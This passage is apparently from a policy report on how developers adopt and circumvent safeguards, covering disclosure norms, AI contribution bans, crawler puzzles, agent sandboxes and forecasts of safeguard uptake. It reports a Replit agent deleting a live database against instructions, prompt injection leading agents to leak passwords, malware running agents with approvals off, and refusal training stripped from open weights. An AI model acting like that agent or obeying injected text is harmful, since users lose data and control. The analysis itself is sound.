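Security researchers also limit what they publish and when. In the 1990s, someone who found a flaw could report it privately to the software's maker, but the maker often did nothing for months. Subscribers to Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993, instead posted the details publicly, sometimes with working attack code, and called this full disclosure. They argued that only embarrassment made companies fix their products, and that users couldn't protect themselves from flaws they had never heard of.

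Companies replied that attackers read the list too. In October 2001, after the Code Red and Nimda worms had spread through known flaws in Microsoft's software, the company's Scott Culp called the practice "information anarchy". Many researchers took this as an attempt to silence them. In 2002, two security specialists proposed disclosure rules to the body that sets internet standards, but had to withdraw them.

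The compromise that researchers eventually accepted depends on a deadline:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately.
2. The maker confirms it and prepares a fix.
3. They publish together when the fix is ready. If the deadline passes first, the finder may publish alone.

A researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy in 2000 that gave companies five working days to reply to a report of a security flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, set a 90-day deadline in 2014 for companies to fix a flaw before the team published the details.

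The person who finds a flaw holds off on publishing it but can still threaten to, and that threat seems to be what makes companies act. In a 2010 study, Ashish Arora and colleagues found that public disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. By mid-2019, companies had fixed about 96% of the flaws reported by Google's Project Zero in time, although a report from Google is harder to ignore than one from a student.

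Part of the argument was over Microsoft's name for its preferred practice, "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible. In June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a researcher at Google, published a Windows flaw five days after reporting it, because he and Microsoft could not agree on a deadline. The next month Microsoft changed the name to the more neutral "coordinated vulnerability disclosure".

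Nobody can compel the people who find security flaws or the people who make the software to take part, and some volunteers have stopped. In June 2025 Nick Wellnhofer, who maintained the widely used library libxml2, announced that he would treat security flaws like any other bug and no longer keep reports secret. He was spending several hours a week, unpaid, on reports about code that large companies used. PyPI had heard the same objection to 2FA, that volunteers were doing unpaid work for companies, but Wellnhofer could stop doing the work without losing access to anything.

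### Rules about AI-written contributions

Open-source maintainers now also restrict how other people use AI. In *You can contribute if you*, Robles and German (2026) studied the written policies of 209 projects. Of these, 118 came from an earlier study that had checked the 1,000 most-starred active projects on GitHub. A volunteer's public list supplied 106, including 15 already in the first group. Robles and German developed their categories by reading 12 policies, had Claude sort the rest, and then checked every result themselves.

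They found that 42 projects ban AI contributions and 34 regulate them. Most of the others allow them. Each project could give several reasons:

| Reason | Projects that ban AI | Projects that regulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Burden on maintainers | 81% | 88% |
| Code quality | 79% | 100% |
| Copyright and licences | 57% | 26% |
| Contributors must certify their right to submit the code | 36% | Not reported |
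| Community trust or human conversation | 36% | 41% |
| Newcomers' learning | 33% | 35% |
| Ethics, including labour and the environment | 19% | Not reported |
| Security | 7% | Not reported |

Maintainers could once treat effort as a rough sign of quality, because a person who had spent a weekend on a change probably understood it. AI reduces the effort needed to produce a plausible change, but not the effort needed to review it. The developers of the Zig programming language say they review beginners' poor code partly to train future colleagues, and that this time is wasted if a beginner only passes their comments to a chatbot. All 34 projects that regulate AI require contributors to understand what they submit.

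Robles and German sorted the 42 bans by main reason and found that 18 rested on quality, 16 on legal doubts and 8 on ethics. Better models and a clear court ruling could therefore together remove the main reason for 34 of them. The other eight bans would probably remain even if AI wrote perfect code.

Fewer than 20 of the 1,000 popular GitHub projects had bans, and most had no policy. About 38 of the 42 bans are on the volunteer's list, which deliberately covers a wide range of opinion and where 36% of projects have a ban. The other four or so appear only in the GitHub group, so the group's total would stay below 20 even if all 15 projects that are also on the volunteer's list had bans. The 42 bans therefore do not mean that a fifth of open-source projects reject AI.

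Several projects restrict AI-written text more than AI-written code. NumPy and SciPy, two scientific libraries, accept AI-written code if the contributor discloses it, but they don't accept AI-written bug reports. Maintainers can test code, but it can take them hours of trying to reproduce a bug to find out that it was invented. At the end of January 2026, the data-transfer program curl stopped paying for reports of security flaws after its maintainers received a flood of AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist.

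These rules are compatible with freedom zero because they cover what a project accepts and leave everyone free to use its code. Someone who dislikes Zig's ban can copy Zig and develop the copy with AI. The rules don't always bind the people who write them, and five projects, including the terminal program Ghostty, let maintainers exempt trusted contributors. Like the credit lines that name an AI tool in a commit, the rules rely largely on contributors' honesty, since a reviewer often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote competent code.

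### A dispute over compromise

On 18 June 2026 the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free and open-source software (FOSS) projects and enforces copyleft licences, published *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*. Its staff wrote the recommendations with volunteers, according to its *LLM Backed Generative AI Recommendations* (2026). The Conservancy asks people to review, understand and disclose AI-assisted work, according to Linuxiac's *Software Freedom Conservancy Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Code*. It also warns developers not to let their skills decay.

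It recommends that communities "support, not just tolerate" people who refuse to use AI, but also that projects not shun contributors who do use it. The second recommendation drew most of the anger in the replies to the Software Freedom Conservancy's announcement. One person called complete refusal the minimum acceptable position. Another asked why a project that would reject clip art with a doubtful licence should accept code with the same problem. Others objected to the energy AI uses, to low-paid work in poorer countries, and to the transfer of power from programmers to the owners of models.

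Bradley Kuhn, who helped draft the recommendations, answered many of them. He compared shunning AI users to the way free-software activists once treated Apple and Microsoft users, and thought more people would use Linux today if the activists had been kinder. He also pointed out that copyleft's inventors used copyright, a tool they disliked, to keep software free. He wrote that projects could still turn away AI contributions, even with an automatic reply, as long as it was polite.

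Kuhn's critics identified one weakness in his comparison with Apple users. Generated code stays in the project, along with any legal problem it brings, whereas a contributor's choice of laptop leaves no trace there. This objection does not undermine his advice about manners.

The replies are a poor sample of opinion because people who agreed had less reason to write, and the post also had 44 likes. A more measured critic on blog.liw.fi went through all 14 recommendations and found them better than the first reactions had suggested, but was still disappointed. The Linux Foundation's *Guidance Regarding Use of Generative AI Tools for Open Source Software Development* is more permissive and lets contributors submit AI-generated code on certain conditions, such as checking the AI tool's terms.

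### Making crawlers do sums

AI companies collect training data with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. Since 1994 site owners have been able to use a file called robots.txt to list pages that crawlers should avoid, but a crawler can ignore it. Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for open-source projects, reported in 2024 that blocking AI crawlers had cut its daily traffic for downloaded files from 800 to 200 gigabytes.

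In January 2025 the developer Xe Iaso, whose code server Amazon's crawler had overloaded, released a free program called Anubis. Before it shows a page, it gives the visitor's browser a puzzle. The browser must find a number that, when combined with a given text and put through a standard scrambling function, produces a result that starts with a set number of zeros. The result is in base 16, so each digit is zero one time in 16. With four zeros the browser needs on average

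16^4 = 65,536 attempts,

which takes an ordinary computer a second or so. GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, installed Anubis on its code site and found that only 3% of 81,000 requests over two and a half hours passed.

Anubis worked because many crawlers did not run its puzzle's code at all. Ormandy pointed out in August 2025 that solving the puzzle is trivial for a company with servers. At two million attempts a second, a crawler could solve one puzzle for each of 10,000 sites in about five and a half minutes. Also in August, the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that some crawlers had started running the code.

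Some people who oppose DRM began using Anubis, a program that makes a visitor's computer solve a puzzle before it can load a site. The Free Software Foundation refused to use it, although crawlers were putting a heavy load on the foundation's own sites. The foundation objected that Anubis makes a visitor's computer do calculations its owner doesn't want, and classed such programs as a form of malware. Other critics noted that the puzzle shuts out some archives and people who turn off JavaScript for privacy. Anubis's developer, Xe Iaso, later added a check that does not need JavaScript.

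Maintainers who adopted Anubis mostly did so to keep their sites running. Anyone can read its source code, and using Anubis doesn't change what people may do with the software they download from those sites. A company can still train a model on GNOME's code if it fetches a copy without overloading the server.

### Permission prompts and sandboxes

A coding agent can normally run any command that its user can, including one that deletes every file. Permission prompts make it ask first. A sandbox uses the operating system to block certain actions, even when nobody is watching. The sandbox Anthropic added to Claude Code in October 2025 lets commands change files only in the project's folder and connect only to approved sites. Without the limit on connections, instructions hidden in a web page could trick the agent into sending out passwords, and without the limit on files, the agent could change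 the settings that confine it.

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most requests are harmless, so this does not prove that users approve without reading. To measure how often they do, a researcher would have to mix harmful requests in with the ordinary ones and count how many got through. But people who nearly always accept a prompt learn to accept the next one. Anthropic's staff saw 84% fewer prompts with the sandbox on.

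Many people turn off the approval prompts. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them seem to have stopped approving each step and instead supervise the agent generally, which is less work but can be too late to stop a command that deletes something.

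In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it not to change anything. In August, attackers published a malicious version of Nx, a popular build tool, on npm. Its install script looked for AI agents on the victim's computer and ran them with permission prompts switched off to search for passwords and keys.

Companies changed their defaults in response to incidents like these. Replit separated test databases from live ones. In July 2026 npm stopped running packages' install scripts unless the user allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). There is less evidence that users changed their habits. Anthropic's figures on automatic approval come from the months after both incidents.

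### Who adopts, who benefits and who pays

Developers seem to accept these controls largely because the controls protect the people who adopt them, the community runs them, and anyone can inspect them. However, adopters often shift the burden to someone else.

| Control | Who decides | Who benefits most | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | The registry | People who install packages | Maintainers |
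| Coordinated disclosure | The finder and the maker | People who use the software | The maker, who must fix it in time |
| Limits on AI contributions | The project | Its maintainers | Contributors |
| Anubis | The site's operator | The operator | Visitors |
| Agent sandbox | The user | The user | The user |

The sandbox is the only one of these controls that the same person chooses, benefits from and puts up with. A maintainer who installs Anubis or bans AI code is mainly restricting strangers, as Anthropic does when it limits Fable. But the strangers a maintainer restricts have better remedies, because they can read the rule, argue with the people who wrote it, and copy the project if they lose the argument.

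Two-factor login is hard to reconcile with this explanation. It protected maintainers from account theft and was available to them for years before it became compulsory, yet fewer than 7% of npm users had it. Protecting the adopter was evidently not enough to produce uptake. Community control wasn't necessary, since GitHub belongs to Microsoft and still got nearly 95% of the contributors it selected to comply.

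Enforcement at a single point better explains the uptake of two-factor authentication on PyPI. Maintainers who refused could no longer publish where users looked for packages, while those who agreed lost only a few minutes and could use a free app. The atomicwrites maintainer could leave, but Python's users would still look for packages on PyPI. The requirement is more like a control on a hosted model than one on an open-weight model, because the registry runs the check on its own servers, where nobody outside can remove it.

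The protests probably faded because the rule takes little effort to follow and has a narrow purpose. It checks that the right person is logging in and does not assess what the package does. If a registry also refused packages with harmful uses, maintainers would have to accept its judgement of their work, which is much closer to what Ronacher feared in 2022.

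## Forecasts of uptake and circumvention

Few developers used two-factor login until package registries required it, and then most adopted it. If a safeguard's design explains its uptake this well outside AI, it should be possible to forecast how developers will treat new and upcoming AI safeguards.

### The cases side by side

The table below lists 17 safeguards from older and newer disputes. Two of its figures come from recent counts. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Use-restricted licences were kept in 4.2% of the steps from model to application, compared with 0.4% in the team's 2025 audit of a different sample. *Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. The 12,360 entries that 10a Labs linked to refusal removal would be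 about 0.5% of that total.

| Safeguard | Who controls it | Whom it serves | Where it runs | Default | Can one workaround serve everyone? | Trust in sponsor | Legal backing | Uptake | Time until circumvention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | US government | Police, public | User's phone | Off | Yes | Low | No duty to buy | Few private buyers | About a year, in a laboratory |
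| DVD encryption | Film studios | Studios | User's player | On | Yes | Low | Strong | All licensed players | About two years |
| Sony BMG's XCP | Record company | Record company | User's computer | On, hidden | Yes | Low | Strong | 4.7 million discs, then a recall | No figure |
| Denuvo | Game publisher | Publisher | User's computer | On | For one game | Low | Strong | Many publishers | Days to months |
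| Protected web video | Studios, streaming services | Studios | Both | On | For one film | Mixed | Strong | All major browsers | No figure |
| Go telemetry | Go team | Maintainers | User's computer | Off | Not needed | Mixed | None | About 1% | Not needed |
| Ubuntu's survey | Canonical | Canonical | User's computer | On, after a screen | Not needed | Mixed | None | 67% | Not needed |
| Use-restricted licences | Model developer | Third parties | Nowhere (a legal term) | Developer must copy it | Yes | Mixed | Doubtful | 0.4% to 4.2% of steps to applications | Immediate |
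| Stable Diffusion's watermark | Developer, then interface makers | Viewers | User's computer | On officially, optional or absent in popular interfaces | Yes | Mixed | None in 2022 | Low, but no count | Immediate |
| Claude's text watermark | Anthropic | Readers | Server | On | No | Mixed | EU law | New and older models | Immediate, one text at a time |
| Refusal training in open weights | Developer, until download | Public | User's computer | On | Yes | Mixed | Little | No usage figure | About a week |
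| Fable's classifiers and logs | Anthropic | Public, Anthropic | Server | On | Until Anthropic blocks it | Mixed | Little | All users, though some businesses can avoid the logs | Three days |
| Identity checks | AI company | Public, company | Server | On for some uses | No | Low | None | No figure | No figure |
| Chip location checks | Nvidia | US government | Chip and server | On for foreign cloud firms | No | Low in China | Bill pending | Over 100,000 processors | No figure |
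| Two-factor login | Package registry | Package users | Server | Compulsory | No | Mixed | None | Nearly 95% of those GitHub told | Phishing in 2025 |
| Agent permission prompts | User | User | User's computer | On | Not needed (a setting) | Not an issue | None | 80% of new users' sessions, under 60% of experienced users' | Immediate |
| AI credit lines in code | Developer | Reviewers | User's computer | On in Claude Code | Not needed (a setting) | Not an issue | None | 80% of Claude commits, 9% of Copilot's | Immediate |

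The trust column is the least reliable. It is a rough judgement based mostly on how people reacted to each safeguard, so it can't be used to explain those reactions.

### A rule from the older disputes

Key escrow, copy protection and telemetry suggest a forecasting rule with four parts. The numbers in it are there so that it can fail.

1. If refusing a safeguard means losing something people want, more than half of them comply. Viewers accepted protected web video because they wanted the films, while Clipper offered buyers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.
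2. If refusing costs nothing, the default decides. More than half keep a feature that is already on, as with Ubuntu's survey, and fewer than 10% turn on one that is off, as with Go's.
3. If a lock runs on the user's machine and one person's workaround can serve everyone, somebody publishes one. DVD encryption lasted about two years, but hackers needed only weeks to replace the key for its successor. The rule therefore allows three years for a new kind of lock and a few weeks for a familiar one.
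4. If a sponsor hides a control or imposes it without asking, people protest, and the sponsor gives up the secrecy or the default but keeps the rest. Sony BMG could still limit copying after its settlement, and Go kept its telemetry as an option.

Each part rests on only a few examples. The fourth doesn't fit all the older cases, since Apple abandoned its photo scanner completely and GitHub kept collecting data by default after mild criticism.

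### Thirteen predictions for the newer cases

| What the rule predicts | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Most Stable Diffusion users keep the watermark | Popular interfaces left it out or made it optional | Miss |
| Somebody publishes a way to run Stable Diffusion without it | Several volunteers did | Hit |
| Fewer than 10% of applications keep a model's use-restricted licence | 0.4% and 4.2% in two audits | Hit |
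| Fewer than 10% of adapted models keep the original licence | About 85% did, counting licences of every kind | Miss |
| Refusal-removed copies of a new open-weight model appear within weeks | An uploader advertised one for Kimi K3.1 Pro in about a week | Hit |
| Anthropic stops hiding Fable's limit on AI research but keeps the limit | It did so within a day or so | Hit |
| Google's marking of Gemini's text provokes a protest | Very little protest followed | Miss |
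| Most commits made with Claude credit it | 80% | Hit |
| Fewer than 10% of commits made with Copilot credit it | 9% | Hit |
| Fewer than 10% of npm users choose two-factor login | 6.44% | Hit |
| Fewer than 10% of active GitHub users choose it | 16.5% | Miss |
| More than half enable it when GitHub requires it | Nearly 95% | Hit |
| Permission prompts stay on in most coding-agent sessions | About 80% for new users, under 60% for experienced ones | Hit |

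The rule gets nine cases right and four wrong. Its failure with Stable Diffusion is the most useful of the four, because the developer's default hardly mattered once volunteers had repackaged the software. A better rule would use the default set by whoever packages the version people install.

The score of nine out of 13 overstates the rule's accuracy because its thresholds were set after the outcomes were known. Several of the predictions also test the same idea about defaults, so they are not independent. Even if all 13 were, the standard 95% interval for the rule's true success rate would be about 42% to 87%.

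The rule also takes the sponsor's decisions as given, so it could not have predicted that OpenAI would hold back a working watermark, that Google would drop its restrictions on Gemma, or that a government order would take Fable offline for nearly three weeks. Those decisions probably affected more people than any workaround did.

### Eight forecasts to the end of 2028

The probabilities here are judgements made for this report, informed by the rule but not calculated from a formula. Each forecast describes the situation on 31 December 2028 unless it gives another date.

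1. **Watermarks in open image tools: 25%.** At least three of the five most-starred open-source interfaces for image generation on GitHub add an invisible watermark or a signed provenance note by default. Stable Diffusion's interfaces point the other way, and Europe's marking rules will be hard to enforce against volunteers. To settle it, someone could install all five, make 100 pictures with each on the default settings and run the matching detectors.

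2. **Compliance with use-restricted licences: 90%.** Such licences survive fewer than 10% of the steps from model to application. Jewitt and colleagues know of no tool that automatically traces licences along the whole chain, so most developers get no warning. A repeat of their 2026 audit on data from 2028 would settle the forecast. It would have to use the same method, given the gap between the team's own two results.

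3. **The share of models with use policies: 60%.** Fewer than 15% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face refer to an acceptable-use policy, down from 21.2% in January 2026. Gemma supplied 3.4 points of that figure, according to Chae and colleagues, and its newest version has no such terms. Laufer and colleagues could also arrange licences in an order that accounts for 84% of the changes between models and their adaptations, and seven of the first eight were commercial or otherwise restrictive. But old models can stay popular for years, which makes this a close call. A repeat of the January count would settle it.

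4. **The supply of refusal-removed models: 60%.** Hugging Face lists at least 13,000 models under the tags that Stokel-Walker used, twice the number in July 2026. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that one common type grew from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 by May 2026. That growth would justify a higher probability if Nvidia were not buying the site. A search for the same tags would settle the forecast, although a ban could make it fail while copies spread elsewhere.

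5. **The speed of refusal removal: 85%.** For at least eight of the ten most-downloaded open-weight language models released between January and November 2028, somebody publishes a refusal-removed copy within 30 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro and the third part of the rule both support this. Upload dates would settle it. A training method that made refusals much harder to remove would be the likeliest reason for it to fail.

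6. **Acceptance of identity checks: 90% and 35%.** OpenAI and Anthropic both still ask some customers for a government identity document (90%). At least one of them asks every new individual customer who wants its most capable public model (35%). The experience with two-factor login suggests that people will comply to keep access, but an identity document reveals far more than a login code. The companies' help pages would settle both forecasts. A published figure for how many people give up when asked would be better evidence of acceptance.

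7. **Chip location checks: 65% and 40%.** A US rule requires exported advanced AI chips to have some mechanism for detecting diversion (65%), and for at least some chips that mechanism has to be a location signal (40%). The first figure combines a chance of about 80% that the Chip Security Act becomes law soon with a similar chance that the Commerce Department then acts in time. The published rule would settle both.

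8. **Isolation of coding agents: 70%.** At least two of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI confine commands to a sandbox by default on a new Mac or Linux installation. Sandboxes save users effort by cutting the number of prompts, and npm has already changed a risky default of its own. Anyone could settle this on a clean computer by checking whether the agent can change a file outside the project folder before the user has altered any setting.

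The chip forecast depends on details of the bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, points out that a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first.

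The feasibility of chip tracking is a smaller obstacle than it was. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Congressman Bill Foster recalls Nvidia assuring him that tracking is feasible, although the company never put this in writing.

### Other histories give other answers

Someone who started from different technologies would have written a different rule. In a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He looks at how dangerous each was, whether it had both civilian and military uses, how hard it was to enter the field, and whether it involved something physical that governments could control.

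He uses encryption as a warning, but two of the other histories include clear successes. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, and one of those gave them up. In the 1970s, biologists paused certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they had agreed on safety rules, and laboratories everywhere complied. Scientists had less success restraining the editing of human embryos. In 2018 a Chinese researcher announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies, which breached his country's regulations.

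Vermeer thinks parts of nuclear governance could be useful if dangerous AI systems stay expensive and depend on hardware that governments can track. If they become cheap to build, he warns against repeating the encryption controls and prefers agreement among researchers and companies, as in genetics. By this reasoning, a rule based on software and films is probably too pessimistic about chips, which is one reason the chip forecast relies more on the bill's progress than on Clipper.

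He chose his four technologies partly because influential people already cite them in debates about AI, and partly because they differ from one another. People with a stake in the outcome also choose their comparisons. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes an argument much like the one against key escrow. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, compares location checks with satellite navigation and notes that chips already report their temperature and power use. Those readings don't reveal where a chip is, so they show only that chips routinely send data.

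The comparison between open-weight models and open-source software is imperfect. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) argues that most open-weight models aren't open source in the usual sense, because their makers publish the weights but not the training data. Intel's engineers can offer improvements to the main Linux project, but outsiders can't improve Llama in the same way. They also can't build its next generation from the published weights, which the essay compares to working out a recipe from a finished cake.

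Jewitt and colleagues recall that when the makers of Terraform, a tool for managing cloud computers, changed its licence, more than 140 companies moved to an independent version within six weeks. People who dislike a model's refusals can remove them, but they have to wait for the company to publish a better model. The supply of models with refusals removed therefore depends on a few companies continuing to release weights, which makes the fourth and fifth forecasts less certain than the history of DVDs suggests. Removal itself is no harder, and Nobel and colleagues report that a determined person can strip out safeguards for less than $200.

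### Famous failures and quiet majorities

Clipper, DVDs and Sony BMG's discs are famous because they went wrong in public. Few people write the history of a control that nobody minded. Suppose companies introduce 100 controls and ten of them cause a protest. If historians record all ten of those but only one in ten of the 90 quiet ones, the record will contain

10 / (10 + 9) ≈ 53%

protests, although the true rate was 10%. The real proportions are unknown, but the bias surely runs in this direction, and it affects the fourth part of the rule most.

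These cases draw heavily on security research, where written records are also incomplete. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) observe in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that much of what security researchers learned about openness survives as folklore. They describe a consensus that took decades to form, so two-year forecasts should not assume that one about AI will form in that time.

Vocal developers can differ greatly from typical ones. The argument over Go's telemetry drew 506 comments. Even if each came from a different person, that is less than one commenter for every 5,000 of the three million installations Russ Cox assumed. Models altered to remove refusals are also a small share of the repositories on Hugging Face, about one in 216. But repository counts are a poor measure of use, because thousands of repositories may have no users while a single popular one has many.

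A small group can decide whether a much larger one uses a safety mechanism, as the volunteers who developed Stable Diffusion's interfaces did. Asking a dozen maintainers what they think may therefore be more useful for forecasting uptake than surveying 10,000 developers.

### Do norms predict anything that convenience does not?

The first two parts of the rule concern effort and defaults, not beliefs. They produced nine of the 13 predictions and six of the nine correct ones. Someone who thought developers had no principles and simply avoided trouble would have made the same nine predictions. The fourth part, the only one about norms, led to a correct prediction for Fable and an incorrect one for Gemini.

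Money also helps to explain several of the sponsors' decisions, such as OpenAI's on its watermark and Nvidia's on tracking.

Licences are weaker evidence of norms than they first appear. In the audit by Jewitt and colleagues, copyleft terms survived 39.0% of the steps from model to application, while use-restricted terms survived 4.2%. This would be expected if programmers respected free-software licences and rejected bans on particular uses. But those principles should produce the same order in the step from dataset to model, where copyleft terms survived 0.9% of the time and use-restricted terms 55.8%.

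Habit and tools explain the reversal better, because software developers have had decades of practice with copyleft and model makers are used to AI licences. Some organisations may also publish a dataset and the model trained on it under the same terms. The sample is also limited, since only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data.

Norms explain more of the objections when a control causes users little inconvenience, as with Go's telemetry and Fable's hidden limit. In both cases the sponsor kept the function but changed how it treated users. Norms may therefore predict whether a company has to disclose a control or ask permission better than they predict how many people will use it. They may also stop some controls from being proposed at all, and those controls never appear in a table like this one.

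Some causes in the table nearly always occur together, so their effects cannot be separated. One shared workaround could defeat most of the locks on users' own machines but hardly any of the controls on servers. Denuvo is a partial exception, and it does seem to hold up better than DVD encryption did. Only the copy-protection cases have strong legal backing, so the table provides little evidence of what a law would do for an AI safeguard. Most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary in February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

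An experiment could separate the effects of norms and convenience better than more historical evidence would. The maker of a code editor could randomly assign users to have the same harmless usage report on or off by default. Within each group, half would be told that the data goes to the editor's volunteer maintainers and half that it goes to a large company. If uptake differed by recipient among users with the same default, convenience could not explain the difference.
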